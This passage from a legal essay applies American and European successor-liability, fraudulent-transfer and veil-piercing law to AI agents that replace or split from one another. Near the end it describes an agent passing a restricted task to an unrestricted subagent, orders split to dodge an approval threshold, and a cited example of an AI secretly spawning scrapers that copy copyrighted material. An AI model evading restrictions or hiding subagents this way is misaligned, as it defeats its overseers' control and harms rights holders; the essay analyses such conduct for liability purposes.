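*Knapp* is useful when an agent still exists but no longer does anything. If the freight company leaves agent A installed without credentials or tasks, A resembles Textile Machine Works in the months before it dissolved. The fact that nobody has deleted A's files would be a poor reason to conclude that agent D cannot be A's successor.

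The comparison with shareholders is less exact. Shareholders are not usually liable for their company's debts, so they can leave the debts in an old company and keep benefiting from its business through a new one. Alito explained that the ownership factor is meant to catch owners who keep assets "artificially cleansed of liability" at other people's expense. An agent's deployer can't escape debts merely by changing agents, because the deployer owed them from the start.

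### The same company runs both agents

When the freight company replaces agent A with agent D, all four factors are present. The company owns both agents, A has stopped, and D fulfils A's open orders using A's memory and accounts. But the supplier with a $200,000 claim doesn't need to prove any of this, because the freight company itself remains liable.

The four factors suggest that D should inherit the restriction that barred agent A from dealing with a particular supplier. Ownership contributes very little to that conclusion, because the freight company owns every agent it runs. If it started a payroll agent on the day A stopped, both would have the same owner, but nobody would call the payroll agent A's successor. Within one company, the useful evidence is whether the new agent took over the old one's memory, accounts and tasks.

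*Farris* is a sensible guide to closer cases. Cohen wrote that a court should consider a transaction's consequences and the purpose of the law in question, as well as the transaction's individual elements. If A made the original wrong payment because its memory contained the wrong bank details, D has received the cause of the mistake and the bar should apply to it. The case for the bar is weaker if A's model misread the invoice and D runs on a different model that does not make that error.

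### A stranger buys the agent for cash

In the earlier example, the freight company sells agent A to a rival for $150,000 in cash, pays the money to its owners and closes. In this version, the freight company owns no trucks, so A's memory and supplier accounts are most of its business. The rival loads A's memory into its own agent D and keeps buying from the same suppliers.

Under the rule in *Cargo Partner*, the supplier with the $200,000 claim could not use de facto merger to recover from the rival, because the freight company's owners have no stake in the rival. The supplier might pursue those owners for the $150,000, or try to prove that the rival agreed to take on the debt. In New York, the supplier might also argue mere continuation using the factors in the landlord's case. But agent D's use of the same memory to place the same orders would not make the rival liable under a strict ownership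 test.

If the freight company did have trucks and kept running them after it sold agent A, the supplier could still sue it, but the supplier's claim against the rival would be even weaker. In *Berg Chilling*, a close comparison, Hull Corporation sold its freeze-drying division for $6 million in cash. The buyer kept the same staff, products and telephone number, and its marketing materials called the division the "continuation" of Hull. Berg, a customer whose freeze dryers from Hull had never worked properly, tried to recover its losses from the buyer. Alito held that the buyer was not liable as Hull's successor, because it had paid in cash and Hull had continued to run its other divisions for years. By the time of the appeal, Hull had closed and had no assets, so Berg could probably collect nothing on Hull's own liability.

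An ownership test would also free agent D from the restrictions on A. Freeing D from the supplier bar does no harm, because the bar protected the freight company's money and the rival can decide for itself whom to trust. Freeing D from the regulator's order about customs declarations could do harm if the regulator issued it because A's memory contained wrong tariff codes, since the rival now has those codes.

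The sale price can take the place of the assets for creditors, who can share the $150,000, but it does not correct a customs declaration. For restrictions that protect outsiders, whether the buyer received the faulty part of the agent matters more than whether the old owners kept a stake. A regulator could avoid the problem by applying its order to any agent that uses A's memory, whoever owns it.

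### The seller takes a share in the buyer

The result changes if the rival pays with new shares. Suppose the shares are worth $150,000, or 15% of the rival's $1 million value after the deal. The freight company gives the shares to its owners and dissolves, and the rival pays the overdue bills from the suppliers that D needs. This closely resembles the exchange in *Knapp*, and all four factors are present. Reed Smith, a law firm, warns private equity buyers that issuing shares to a seller's owners can establish continuity of ownership.

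If a court found a de facto merger, the rival would owe the full $200,000, even though it had acquired assets worth only $150,000. Payment would reduce the rival's value to $800,000. The freight company's former owners would bear $30,000 of that loss through their 15% stake, and the rival's original owners would bear the other $170,000. This seems hard on the original owners, who had nothing to do with agent A's mistake, but they could have asked about claims before the deal, paid less or arranged insurance, while the supplier had no part in the negotiations.

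The rival could probably avoid this liability by offering 15% of D's profits for five years instead of 15% of its shares. Under *Cargo Partner*, a right to profits is not ownership, even if it is worth as much to the seller. The outcome is less certain when the buyer pays with both cash and shares. Alito found only one federal trial court that had applied Pennsylvania law to hold a buyer liable after a sale partly for cash. Sellers of AI agents may prefer a share of future earnings because nobody knows how long an agent will remain useful. A strict ownership test could therefore miss many deals in which the seller continues to benefit from the agent.

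### Two agents become one

A merger of agents could be more literal than a merger of companies. Suppose a warehouse company has a buying agent, W. The warehouse company and the freight company combine the memories and tools of A and W into a new agent, M, and switch the old agents off. They form a joint company to run M and split its shares equally. The two companies now jointly own what they used to own separately, which is how Sack described a merger.

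The joint company would probably not inherit the old debts, because both parent companies still exist and can pay their own. But M should inherit the restrictions on both A and W, by analogy with a statutory merger, because both agents have stopped and M has taken over their work.

Debts can be added together, but restrictions and promises may conflict. The supplier that A is barred from dealing with might have a contract to sell W $8,000 worth of pallets every month until June. M can't both obey the bar and perform the contract. One reasonable solution is for M to place no new orders with the supplier and have a person approve each payment under the existing contract. The supplier gets what it was promised, and the approvals guard against another wrong payment.

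Combining the agents can also cause a mistake that neither would have made alone. A's memory might include a note that a firm called Northern Packaging has changed its bank account, while W bought from a different firm with the same name. M uses A's note to pay W's supplier and sends $20,000 to the wrong business. If the joint company placed the order, the supplier can still demand its money from that company without relying on successor liability.

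If the joint company has no money, the supplier will want the company's two parents to pay. Continuity of ownership will not help, because successor liability makes a new firm answer for an old firm's obligations, not the other way round. The supplier would have to show that a parent was itself at fault or had guaranteed the debt, or persuade a court to "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the shareholders liable for their company's debts. Sack described the requirements for piercing the veil as stringent.

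## Continuity of enterprise and the product-line rule: tests that look to the work carried on

Under an ownership test, a buyer can pay cash for a business, run it exactly as before and avoid its debts. Some American courts have rejected that result when a defective product injures someone, and look instead at whether the same work continued. This approach seems more promising for AI agents, since an agent's work, memory and customers can all pass to a new agent without any change of ownership.

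### Turner and continuity of enterprise

In July 1969 Charles Turner lost both hands in a power press accident at a Michigan factory. Marks on the press indicated that the T. W. & C. B. Sheridan Company had made it, but that company no longer existed. In 1964 Harris-Intertype had bought its business, name and goodwill (the custom that a good reputation brings) for $6.38 million in cash. The old company renamed itself Nadirehs, which is Sheridan spelled backwards, and dissolved about a week later. Harris formed a new company called Sheridan to carry on the business.

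Harris, the buyer, argued that it was unconnected to the old firm because it had paid cash and the two had no owners in common. It said it had kept the Sheridan name because a buyer can't acquire goodwill while trading under a name the public doesn't know. Williams (1976), writing for Michigan's highest court in *Turner v. Bituminous Cas. Co*, remarked that this explanation was a good argument for continuity. The court held, by three votes to two, that a cash buyer may be liable if the transaction as a whole shows "a basic continuity of the enterprise".

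The court took its factors from the test for a de facto merger but dropped common ownership. Weaver (1999), in *Foster v. Cone-Blanchard Machine Co*, a later decision of the same court, set them out:

- *The business continues*, with much the same managers, staff and premises. This is the main evidence that the firm that made the product still exists in all but law.
- *The seller disappears.* An injured person then has nobody else to sue.
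- *The buyer takes on the debts it needs to.* In doing so it accepts some of the old firm's burdens for its own convenience.
- *The buyer presents itself as the old firm.* Weaver treated this as relevant but separate from the basic test.

The last factor suggests a different reason for liability, which is that a buyer who has advertised the business as continuing should not later deny it. Bashara (1979) relied on this reason in *Haney v. Bendix Corp*, where a Michigan appeals court let a worker with asbestosis sue the new owner of a brake-lining business. About 90% of the production and sales staff and half the managers had stayed. This reasoning suits customers better than workers. A factory might choose a press because its maker still seems to be in business, but the person who operates the press usually has no say in the choice.

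### The ladder in Ray v. Alad

California's highest court adopted a narrower rule based on the product. In July 1968 the Alad Corporation, a ladder manufacturer, sold its factory, name and goodwill for a little over $207,000 in cash. The new owner made the same ladders with the same factory staff, and did not tell its sales representatives to notify customers of the change. The old company dissolved within two months. In March 1969 Herbert Ray fell from a ladder made by the old company in a university laundry room.

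In *Ray v. Alad Corp*, Wright (1977) explained that none of the four traditional exceptions helped Ray. The old and new companies had no owners or directors in common, and nobody disputed that the price was fair. The court still held that a company that buys a manufacturing business and continues its product line can be strictly liable for defective units the old firm made. It gave three justifications.

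One was that the sale and dissolution had virtually destroyed Ray's remedy. By the time he fell, the old company had paid its known debts and distributed the rest to its shareholders. The law did not require it to keep money for people who had not yet been hurt, and liability insurance usually covers only accidents that happen while the policy is in force.

The new company could also spread the cost of accidents among its customers, as the old one had done. It had the designs and the staff, so it could estimate how many old ladders might fail. If five a year caused injuries costing $40,000 each, the company would need $200,000 a year. If it sold 20,000 new ladders a year, it could raise that by adding $10 to the price of each.

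Finally, the court thought liability was fair. The new company was profiting from a reputation that the old one could not have enjoyed without being liable for defects in its ladders, and under a maxim in California's Civil Code, whoever takes the benefit must bear the burden. Without the rule, the old owners could also have charged more for a business free of future claims.

The two doctrines can give different results. If a buyer dismisses the staff and moves the factory but keeps making the same ladder, the product-line rule would still apply, though continuity of enterprise might not. If the buyer keeps the staff and factory but switches to making shelves, the product-line rule no longer applies, while continuity of enterprise might.

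The product-line rule suits AI developers better than AI deployers. Suppose a small developer licenses a model that steers warehouse forklifts, then sells its business and dissolves. The buyer markets the next version under the same name. Eight months later, a forklift running the old version hits a worker. If a court treats the model as a product, all three justifications in *Ray* apply. The original developer is no longer there to sue, the buyer has the training and test records it needs to estimate the risk, and customers trust the new version because of the old one.

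The rule would be less help to the supplier owed $200,000 by the freight company. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc*, a landslide damaged an apartment complex, and the owner sued the company that had bought an engineering firm's assets. Sills (1999) refused to extend the rule to ordinary negligence. Most losses a buying agent causes, such as a wrong payment or a missed deadline, would lead to claims in negligence or contract. Even for defective products, California courts have seldom used the rule. According to Stanley (1998), a lawyer at Reed Smith, a ruling that year was only the second in more than twenty years to hold a successor liable under it.

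Michigan has kept continuity of enterprise within similar limits. A Michigan Court of Appeals opinion (2015) quotes a decision that refused to apply *Turner* to help a creditor who had won a judgment, because the reasons for protecting injured people did not extend to creditors. The federal appeals court in New York has been more flexible. The National Law Review describes a contract dispute over a travel business in which that court listed six factors for continuity of enterprise, including why the new company was formed.

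### Why most states refused

Frederick Brandt bought an American Tredex treadmill in January 1981. Six months later, Nissen bought the manufacturer's assets under a contract in which the seller kept liability for treadmills already sold. In the contract, the companies also planned for the seller to stay in existence for five years. Brandt was hurt while adjusting the running treadmill in October 1986, less than three months after the five years ended. The seller dissolved at the end of 1987, and Brandt sued both companies in September 1988.

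Maryland's highest court rejected continuity of enterprise, with two judges dissenting. Chasanow (1991), in *Nissen Corp. v. Miller*, reasoned that even strict liability rests on a kind of fault, putting a defective product on the market, and Nissen had not designed, made or sold Brandt's treadmill. A machine shop with five or ten workers can't spread the cost of old claims among millions of customers, as a large manufacturer may be able to. The court also worried that, under continuity of enterprise, a buyer that took over ten products and dropped one because it was dangerous might still have to pay for injuries from that product.

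The court also answered the argument about benefits and burdens by noting that if old treadmills hurt people, the goodwill Nissen bought will lose value, so Nissen does bear a burden. That is true, but the loss doesn't help pay Brandt's medical bills. The argument about fault is stronger. Still, the outcome was less harsh than it looks, because the seller existed for 14 months after the accident and Brandt could have sued it then.

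Most states have kept the four traditional exceptions. The American Law Institute did the same in section 12 of its 1998 Restatement of products liability law, which leaves out both continuity of enterprise and the product-line rule. In a footnote, the *Nissen* court mentioned a compromise under which a buyer would be liable only for defects it knew or should have known about at the time of purchase.

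Michigan itself restricted *Turner* in *Foster*. A machine made in 1943 caught a worker's hair and tore off her scalp. The business that made the machine had since changed hands twice. The company that owned the business in between still existed and had paid her a $500,000 settlement, but she also sued the current owner, Cone-Blanchard. The court held, by four votes to three, that continuity of enterprise did not apply, because the doctrine's purpose was to help people who had nobody else to sue. The majority also found that Cone-Blanchard had no duty of its own to warn her employer about the machine.

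The dissenting judges thought *Turner* was about identity, so they would have asked whether the company in court was essentially the same enterprise as the one that made the machine, regardless of who else could pay. They pointed out that a subsidiary remains responsible for a product it made in 1943 no matter how often its shares are sold, and saw no reason to treat a plant differently if it carries on the same work under a series of owners.

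The majority's position is sensible for claims for money, at least where the earlier owner can pay in full. The dissent is more useful for obligations that money can't satisfy, such as a regulator's order about customs declarations.

### Labour law and the buyer who knew

American labour law takes a broader view of continuity than most state courts do. In 1963 the Golden State Bottling Company dismissed Kenneth Baker, a driver-salesman, for his union activities. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to organise, ordered the company to reinstate him and pay his lost wages. The company had not complied when it sold the business to All American Beverages in 1968. The Board then ordered All American to reinstate Baker and made both companies liable for the wages.

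In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, although All American was a genuine buyer and had done nothing to Baker. It did so because All American had continued the business without substantial change and had known about the case when it bought. Without the order, employees who had seen Baker lose his job might have concluded that the new employer had the same attitude to unions.

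The buyer's knowledge mattered because someone who knows about an obligation can pay less for the business or require the seller to cover the cost. Golden State had agreed to cover it. The evidence that All American knew was indirect. Eugene Schilling, the manager who had dismissed Baker, stayed on to run the business for the new owner, and the Board did not believe his testimony that he had kept quiet about the case until after the sale.

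The Supreme Court held the buyer liable even though the seller could still pay, which was the majority's reason for releasing the buyer in *Foster*. One apparent reason is that only All American could now give Baker his job back. But the Board did not order All American to stop committing unfair labour practices, as it had ordered buyers in earlier cases to do. The Court thought this consistent with All American having committed none. Under a 1972 decision of the Court, a new employer may have to bargain with the old employer's union but does not have to honour the old wage agreement. So the same degree of continuity can transfer some of the seller's obligations to the buyer but not others.

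A business can differ a good deal from the one it replaces and still be its successor in labour law. Sterlingwale, a textile dyeing company, laid off its production workers in February 1982. A new company opened in its old premises that September and advertised for staff in a newspaper. It did only "commission" dyeing, of fabric that customers already owned, which had been less than half of Sterlingwale's business. Of its first full shift of 55 workers, 36 came from Sterlingwale. In *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's finding of "substantial continuity" and required the new company to bargain with the union. The Board had looked at the change mainly from the point of view of the workers, who used the same machines in the same building under nearly the same supervisors.

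A buyer can avoid these duties by changing the workforce or the business. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Howard Johnson Company, Inc v. Detroit Local Joint Executive Board* (1974), the buyer of a restaurant and motor lodge had hired 45 people, only nine of whom had worked for the sellers. The Court held that the buyer had no duty to arbitrate with the union over the sellers' former employees. In a decision reproduced on FindLaw, a steel company argued that it had significantly changed both a mill and its product, and the court found too little evidence that the company was a successor.

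### The Finnish asphalt cartel

European competition law applies to "undertakings", meaning businesses engaged in economic activity, whatever their legal form. Between 1994 and 2002 several companies in Finland ran a cartel that raised the price of asphalt. Other companies bought all the shares in some of the cartel's members, dissolved those companies and carried on their work. When the city of Vantaa claimed damages for the asphalt it had bought, the new owners argued that under Finnish law only the company that committed the wrong was liable.

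In its 2019 *Skanska* judgment, the European Union's Court of Justice held that the new owners could be liable because the same economic activity had continued. The court reasoned that the threat of damages claims would deter cartels less if companies could escape those claims by restructuring. The judgment is a weaker precedent for a cash sale between strangers, because the new owners had held all the shares in the companies they dissolved. But the court identified the wrongdoer by its activity before deciding which company must pay, and that order of reasoning could also suit AI agents.

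### What continues when one agent replaces another

*Turner* refers to managers, staff and premises, which an AI agent doesn't have. The table below matches these, by analogy, to parts of an agent that serve similar functions. Some of those parts are much easier to replace than a factory.

| Part of the agent | What its continuity is evidence of | How easily a deployer could change it to avoid the test |
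|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its responses) | The new agent will tend to make the same mistakes | Easily. Switching models may take one setting, and light retraining changes the weights but may leave most habits intact |
| Memory | The new agent has the old one's facts, errors and knowledge of its promises | Easily, but at a cost, because deleting it also loses useful knowledge. A reworded summary may keep most of the value |
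| Instructions | The deployer wants the same job done within the same limits | Very easily. Anyone can reword them in minutes |
| Tools and credentials | The new agent can do the same things, including the same harm | New credentials are easy to issue, but the same job needs access to the same accounts |
| Tasks and customers | The business goes on and the same outsiders depend on it | With difficulty, because giving them up means giving up the income |
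| Name shown to others | Outsiders believe they are dealing with the same agent | Very easily, though the reputation may go with the name |
| Operator | The same company can pay, correct faults and keep records | A real change means selling the business. A new shell company costs little |

A test that counted the parts in common would be easy to defeat. In one afternoon, the freight company could give agent D a different model, a new name, reworded instructions and fresh credentials. Four of the seven parts would then differ, but D would still buy the same tyres from the same suppliers, using everything A had learned about them. Alad's new owner similarly redesigned the logo on its ladders.

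It would be better to give most weight to what makes the old agent worth taking over, usually its memory, customers and access to accounts. A deployer can't get rid of these without losing what it wanted from the old agent. A shared model is poor evidence of continuity on its own, but it matters a great deal when the model caused the harm.

Continuity can also be hard to see when the successor is much larger. If a logistics group with 500 agents loads A's memory into one of them, the group as a whole hardly changes. The law firm Jackson Lewis describes a 2018 decision in which a federal appeals court called the same problem between companies a "Big Buyer" loophole. The court told the trial judge to examine how much of the small seller's business had continued, rather than how little the large buyer's had changed. The equivalent question for agents is whether the one that received A's memory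 now does A's work.

The answer may also depend on whose perspective is used. In *Fall River*, the Court assessed the change from the employees' perspective. A supplier sees an agent's name, its orders and the account that pays for them, and would probably not notice if the model changed. A regulator worried about false customs declarations should care about the model and the tariff codes in the agent's memory, but very little about the agent's name.

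### Two versions of agent D

When agent A stops, it leaves behind a ban on dealing with one supplier and an unkept promise to pay $6,000 to another, which has already delivered a load of pallets. The freight company might set up agent D in either of two ways. In the first, D runs on a different developer's model but has A's full memory, accounts and customers. In the second, D runs on A's model but starts with a blank memory and a new job, arranging repairs to the company's trucks.

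Under *Turner*'s factors, D would be A's successor in the first version and not in the second. That settles less than one might expect, because whether the ban should apply depends on why the company imposed it:

| What A left behind | D with a new model and A's memory and customers | D with A's model, a blank memory and a new job |
|---|---|---|
| Ban imposed because A's memory held the wrong bank details | Applies until someone corrects the details | Does not apply |
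| Ban imposed because A's model misread the supplier's invoices | Applies only until tests show that the new model reads them correctly | Applies if D's job could include paying that supplier |
| Ban imposed because the supplier sent false invoices | Applies | Applies |
| Promise to pay $6,000 for pallets | D should pay | The company must give the task to someone else |

If the supplier sent false invoices, continuity is irrelevant, because the ban is about the supplier and the company would want every agent and employee to observe it. The misread invoices are the hardest case for a test based on the work carried on. Suppose the barred supplier also repairs trucks. The repair agent has a different task and none of A's customers, but it has inherited the fault that led to the ban.

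The promise passes to whichever agent takes over the work. In the first version, D has the record of the order and access to the account, so it should pay on time. In the second version, D has neither, so blaming it for a missed payment would be pointless.

A single finding on whether D succeeded A would therefore lead to mistakes in both versions. If D took over everything as A's successor, the ban for misreading invoices would remain even after tests had shown that the new model could read them. If D was not the successor and took over nothing, the repair agent could pay a supplier known for false invoices. Labour law avoids these mistakes by treating each obligation separately, so a new employer can have to give a worker his job without having to keep the rest of the staff on their old wage rates.

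Often nobody will have written down why the company imposed a ban. In that case, keeping the ban in both versions until someone finds out seems best. Avoiding one tyre dealer among many costs the company little, while another wrong payment might cost a lot. The case for keeping the ban would be weaker if the barred supplier were the only source of a part the trucks needed.

### Does taking over the burdens discourage better agents?

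The principle that whoever takes the benefits of a going concern also takes its burdens is appealing when D starts work with A's discounts, contacts and good name. But the *Nissen* court's worry about the buyer that drops a dangerous product applies here too. If a new agent inherits all the old one's burdens, a company may have less reason to replace a bad agent with a better one.

Debts do not have this effect within one company, since the freight company owes the $200,000 whichever agent it runs, but restrictions can. Suppose an insurer requires a person to approve each of A's payments. The approvals cost $2,000 a month in staff time, and A's remaining mistakes cost another $1,500. A better agent's mistakes would cost $200 a month with the approvals, or $500 without them. Installing it costs $24,000, which the company wants to recover within a year.

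If the approvals stay in place permanently, the switch saves $1,300 a month, or $15,600 over the year, so the company will keep the worse agent. If the approvals end at once, the switch saves $3,000 a month, or $36,000 over the year, and the company will make it, but nobody will check the new agent when least is known about it. Requiring approvals only during a three-month trial is a good compromise. The company then saves $30,900 over the year, $3,900 during the trial and $27,000 afterwards, so the switch is still worthwhile. The *Nissen* court's objection is therefore a good argument against permanent restrictions, but a weak one against restrictions that are lifted once the new agent proves better.

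The objection is more serious when the business is sold. In the earlier example, a rival pays $150,000 for A's memory and supplier accounts, and the freight company distributes the money and closes. Suppose the rival intends to replace A's faulty model. If continuity of enterprise made the rival liable for the full $200,000 claim, a rival that knew about the claim would not buy at any price. A useful business might then close, and the supplier might recover nothing.

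A court or legislature could limit the rival's liability to the value of what it received. A rival that knew about the claim would then offer the freight company's owners very little and expect to pay the supplier up to $150,000. The supplier would lose $50,000 instead of $200,000. The owners would have little reason to arrange such a sale, although a creditor or a bankruptcy court might insist on one.

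Even with that limit, a rival that had no way of knowing about the claim would pay $150,000 to the owners and then another $150,000 to the supplier. *Golden State* sensibly solves this by holding the buyer liable only if it had notice. For AI agents, the memory that the buyer acquires might contain evidence of notice. If A's memory contains 40 messages from the supplier demanding its money, A is rather like Schilling, the manager who knew about Baker and stayed with the business.

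The Supreme Court accepted, however, that on a strict view of agency law, All American might not have known what Schilling knew until he started working for it. Similarly, a rival that first loads A's memory the day after the sale learns about the claim too late to negotiate a lower price. A rule that counted only actual knowledge would encourage buyers not to look. The version mentioned in *Nissen*, which covers what the buyer should have known, would give the rival a reason to search A's memory for unpaid claims before signing.

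## Creating a new agent to escape an obligation

Under the *fraud exception*, the last of the four traditional exceptions, a new firm owes an old firm's debts if the parties made the transfer to escape them. Suppose the freight company's owners hear that the supplier is about to sue for $200,000. They move agent A and its accounts to a new company they also own, and leave the old one with almost nothing. The supplier would rely on this exception to seek payment from the new company.

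Courts often decide whether a transfer was fraudulent by borrowing from the law on voidable transfers, which lets a creditor undo a transfer or recover the value of what the debtor gave away. If the new company received assets worth $150,000, the supplier could usually recover at most that amount by challenging the transfer, but the new company would owe the full $200,000 if it were held liable as a successor.

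### Actual intent and the signs of it

The leading American text is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (2014), a model statute that applies only in states that have enacted it. Michigan's version, *MCL 566.34*, has nearly the same wording. A creditor can set aside a transfer that the debtor made "with actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud any creditor", a phrase that goes back to an English statute of 1571.

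Debtors seldom admit such intent, so courts infer it from signs known as "badges of fraud". The model act lists eleven, including a transfer to an insider such as a relative, a transfer of substantially all the debtor's assets, secrecy, a lawsuit or the threat of one, a price that is too low, and the debtor keeping control of the property.

No single sign creates a presumption, and a court should weigh evidence that points the other way. The commission's commentary cites an 1857 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a transfer despite its secrecy, because the debtor had acted in good faith and really given up the property. At the other extreme, a lender seized a steel company's assets at five o'clock on a Friday and passed them to the company's affiliate, which opened for business on Monday morning.

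The Uniform Law Commission concludes that "intent" here depends on whether a transaction goes unacceptably far against creditors' rights. The debtor's private beliefs don't settle the question. In 1932 the Supreme Court set aside a transfer by a man who genuinely believed that his plan was fair and lawful. Entrepreneurs who form a limited liability company when no trouble is in sight do nothing wrong, even if creditors will find it harder to reach their money. But owners who already face a large claim probably act wrongly if they reorganise an existing business in the same way to get that protection. When Arkansas adopted the act in 2017, its legislature declared that this part of the Commission's commentary did not represent Arkansas law.

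### Constructive fraud

A creditor can prove *constructive fraud* without showing bad intent. In the simplest form, the creditor must show that the debtor did not receive "reasonably equivalent value" for what it transferred, and that the debtor was insolvent at the time or became so as a result. This form protects only creditors whose claims existed before the transfer. Later creditors can also object if the debtor received too little and either kept unreasonably small assets for its business or should have realised that it would run up debts it couldn't pay.

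Suppose the freight company has $20,000 in cash and an agent whose memory and supplier accounts are worth $150,000. The company already owes the supplier $200,000. On an accountant's advice, it transfers the agent to its owners' new company for $10,000 to simplify its taxes. The supplier can challenge the transfer even if nobody was thinking about the debt.

If a buyer pays the full $150,000, there is no constructive fraud. The supplier might still prove actual intent, for example if the freight company immediately sent the money abroad. But a buyer that paid a fair price in good faith would have a complete defence.

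### The taxi fleet in Walkovszky v. Carlton

The fraud exception applies to a new firm that has received the old firm's assets. *Veil piercing* can make a company's owners liable, even if no assets have moved.

A taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. It belonged to a company that had two cabs and, apparently, only the legally required $10,000 of insurance on each. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which Walkovszky said shared their finances, supplies, repairs, staff and garages. Walkovszky sued all ten companies and Carlton personally, alleging that the corporate structure was an attempt to defraud the public.

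In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), Judge Fuld of the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim against Carlton but let Walkovszky amend it. If Carlton's ten cab companies were really one business, each would be liable for the others' debts. Carlton himself would be liable only if he was running the business as his own, for instance by moving money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. Fuld rejected the fraud theory because a driver who owns one cab through a company and buys the minimum insurance defrauds nobody, and owning many such companies does not change that. He held that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

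The choice between these theories can greatly change how much a victim can collect. Suppose ten companies each have one buying agent and $5,000, and one of the agents causes a $200,000 loss. The victim can collect $5,000 from that agent's company, or $50,000 if a court treats the ten companies as one business. The victim can collect the rest from the owners only if the court pierces the veil.

Judge Keating, dissenting, thought the owners had deliberately underfunded the companies to avoid paying for accidents that a large fleet was bound to cause. He relied on a US Supreme Court decision that people may not use a company to frustrate the purpose of a statute, even unintentionally. Walkovszky amended his complaint, and on a later appeal in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* all but one of the judges let it proceed.

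English law puts more weight on when the obligation arose. Since a 2013 UK Supreme Court case, English judges have generally pierced the corporate veil only when someone uses a company to evade an obligation they already have. Carlton owed Walkovszky nothing when he set up the taxi companies, so the English rule would probably not have helped Walkovszky either.

### Johnson & Johnson's talc claims

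Johnson & Johnson already faced many claims that its talc products had caused cancer when it tried to move the liabilities into a new company. In October 2021, one of its subsidiaries used a Texas law to divide itself into new companies. McDermott's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Bankruptcy Case for Lack of Good Faith* explains that one of them, LTL Management, received essentially all the talc liabilities, while another received the operating assets. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days after it was created. It then asked the court to shield Johnson & Johnson and its other affiliates, according to Mayer Brown's *Opinion Alert* (2023).

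If LTL had received the claims but no money, the claimants would have had a strong argument that the split was a voidable transfer. Johnson & Johnson instead backed LTL with a $61.5 billion funding agreement, which the court called "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract" (Reorg, 2023). Because of that agreement, the Third Circuit found in *In re LTL Management* (2023) that LTL was not in financial distress and ordered the case dismissed. LTL's own lawyer had told a judge at the start that LTL could not reasonably owe as much as $2 billion. Johnson & Johnson's belief that bankruptcy would be best for everyone, including the claimants, made no difference, even if it was sincere.

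LTL could not easily solve the problem by giving up the funding. According to the World Law Group, Judge Ambro warned that a creditor could probably undo such a release too.

The court did not find the split fraudulent, and it left open whether bankruptcy law permits other splits of this kind. Reed Smith notes in *Impending financial distress is critical fact in good faith finding* that the court gave the split full effect in deciding which company was liable for the claims. The case shows how judges can defeat an attempted escape by looking at a company's finances, without having to decide whether anyone acted dishonestly. The dispute outlasted LTL's bankruptcy, and in July 2026 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer lawsuits, according to ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026).

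### A near copy of a sanctioned agent

Suppose a regulator bars agent A from filing customs declarations. The freight company switches A off on Friday and starts agent D on Monday with the same model, memory and tasks. This resembles what the steel company did over a weekend, but the law on voidable transfers doesn't apply, because no property has left the freight company and the regulator is not trying to collect a debt.

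The regulator probably doesn't need that law. Its order binds the freight company, and a sensible court would read it as covering whatever software now does A's job. The company would have a better defence if the order named one version of A and gave a reason that applied only to that version.

An old English case, *Gilford Motor Co v Horne*, supports this approach. A man who had promised not to take his former employer's customers set up a company to do it for him. The company had promised nothing, just as no order names agent D, but the court granted an injunction against it anyway. Otherwise, anyone could have escaped such a promise by setting up a company.

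### Risky work divided among agents with no assets

A deployer gains little protection from debts by dividing its work among ten agents, because it remains responsible for all of them. To separate the risk from its assets, it would have to put the agents in separate companies, as Carlton did with his cabs, or perhaps use companies run by AIs if the law allowed them. *Walkovszky* would then be a direct precedent, although Fuld relied partly on the legislature's choice of a minimum level of insurance. No American statute seems to set such a minimum for AI agents in general. A judge could treat its absence as a reason to protect victims, or as a sign that the legislature did not want to require insurance.

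Dividing work among several agents can still get around a limit that applies to each agent separately. If an insurer requires a person to approve any order above $10,000, five agents could each order $9,000 worth of tyres, or $45,000 in total, without anyone's approval. Fuld's idea of a single larger business suggests adding the orders together when they serve one purpose and the same company pays for them.

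### Whose intent counts

Sometimes no human plans the evasion. An agent that is not allowed to take a certain step could give the task to a subagent that lacks the restriction, and the deployer might not know that the subagent exists.

The voidable-transfer rules refer to the debtor's intent, and a debtor is a person. If a court counted only a plan made by a human, it would find no evasion here, and deployers would be safer from liability the less they knew about their agents. If the court treated the agent's reasoning as the company's intent, it might conclude that the company had schemed when nobody in it had, which would be a poor basis for punishment.

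Objective tests are a better way to decide whether the old agent's restriction still applies to the new one. A court or auditor could consider how soon the new agent appeared after the restriction, whether it had the same purpose as the old one, whether it lacked the restriction, and whether there was any other reason to create it. They could establish most of this from the deployer's records, without a theory of what a machine wants. Constructive fraud is a good precedent because it lets a creditor undo a transfer without proving that anyone is to blame.

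Blame requires something more. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating an AI system's observable traits as evidence of fault in the people who built or used it:

- The system's goals are evidence of what those people intended.
- Its predictions, including any warnings in its logs, are evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

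In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Suppose the developer had rewarded CreatorBot mainly for gathering data quickly, its logs had contained warnings of probable infringement, and its only safeguard was a list of pirate sites to avoid.

Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph of who influenced whom and give each link a weight. The developer's link would be heavy. The user's would be light, especially if CreatorBot never revealed that it had created subagents, but heavy if the user had told CreatorBot to get around a competitor's access restrictions. CreatorBot's own decision to create the ScraperBots would not excuse the developer, because the developer had failed to control that risk. They compare this with the criminal law on "innocent agents",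 under which a person who uses a blameless intermediary to commit a crime is guilty of it.

The proposal makes good use of evidence that companies often already have. But it perversely rewards developers whose logs contain fewer warnings, because they have less to explain in court. The weights are matters of judgment, so experts might disagree about them. The proposal also accepts that some new behaviour may not be traceable to any design choice. If nobody could have foreseen the behaviour and the safeguards were reasonable, no one would be at fault, and the victim might receive nothing. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), by the same authors, favours strict liability or no-fault compensation where people cannot separate the human contribution from the machine's. That would protect victims better, but some careful companies would have to pay.

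### Why ordinary delegation looks suspicious

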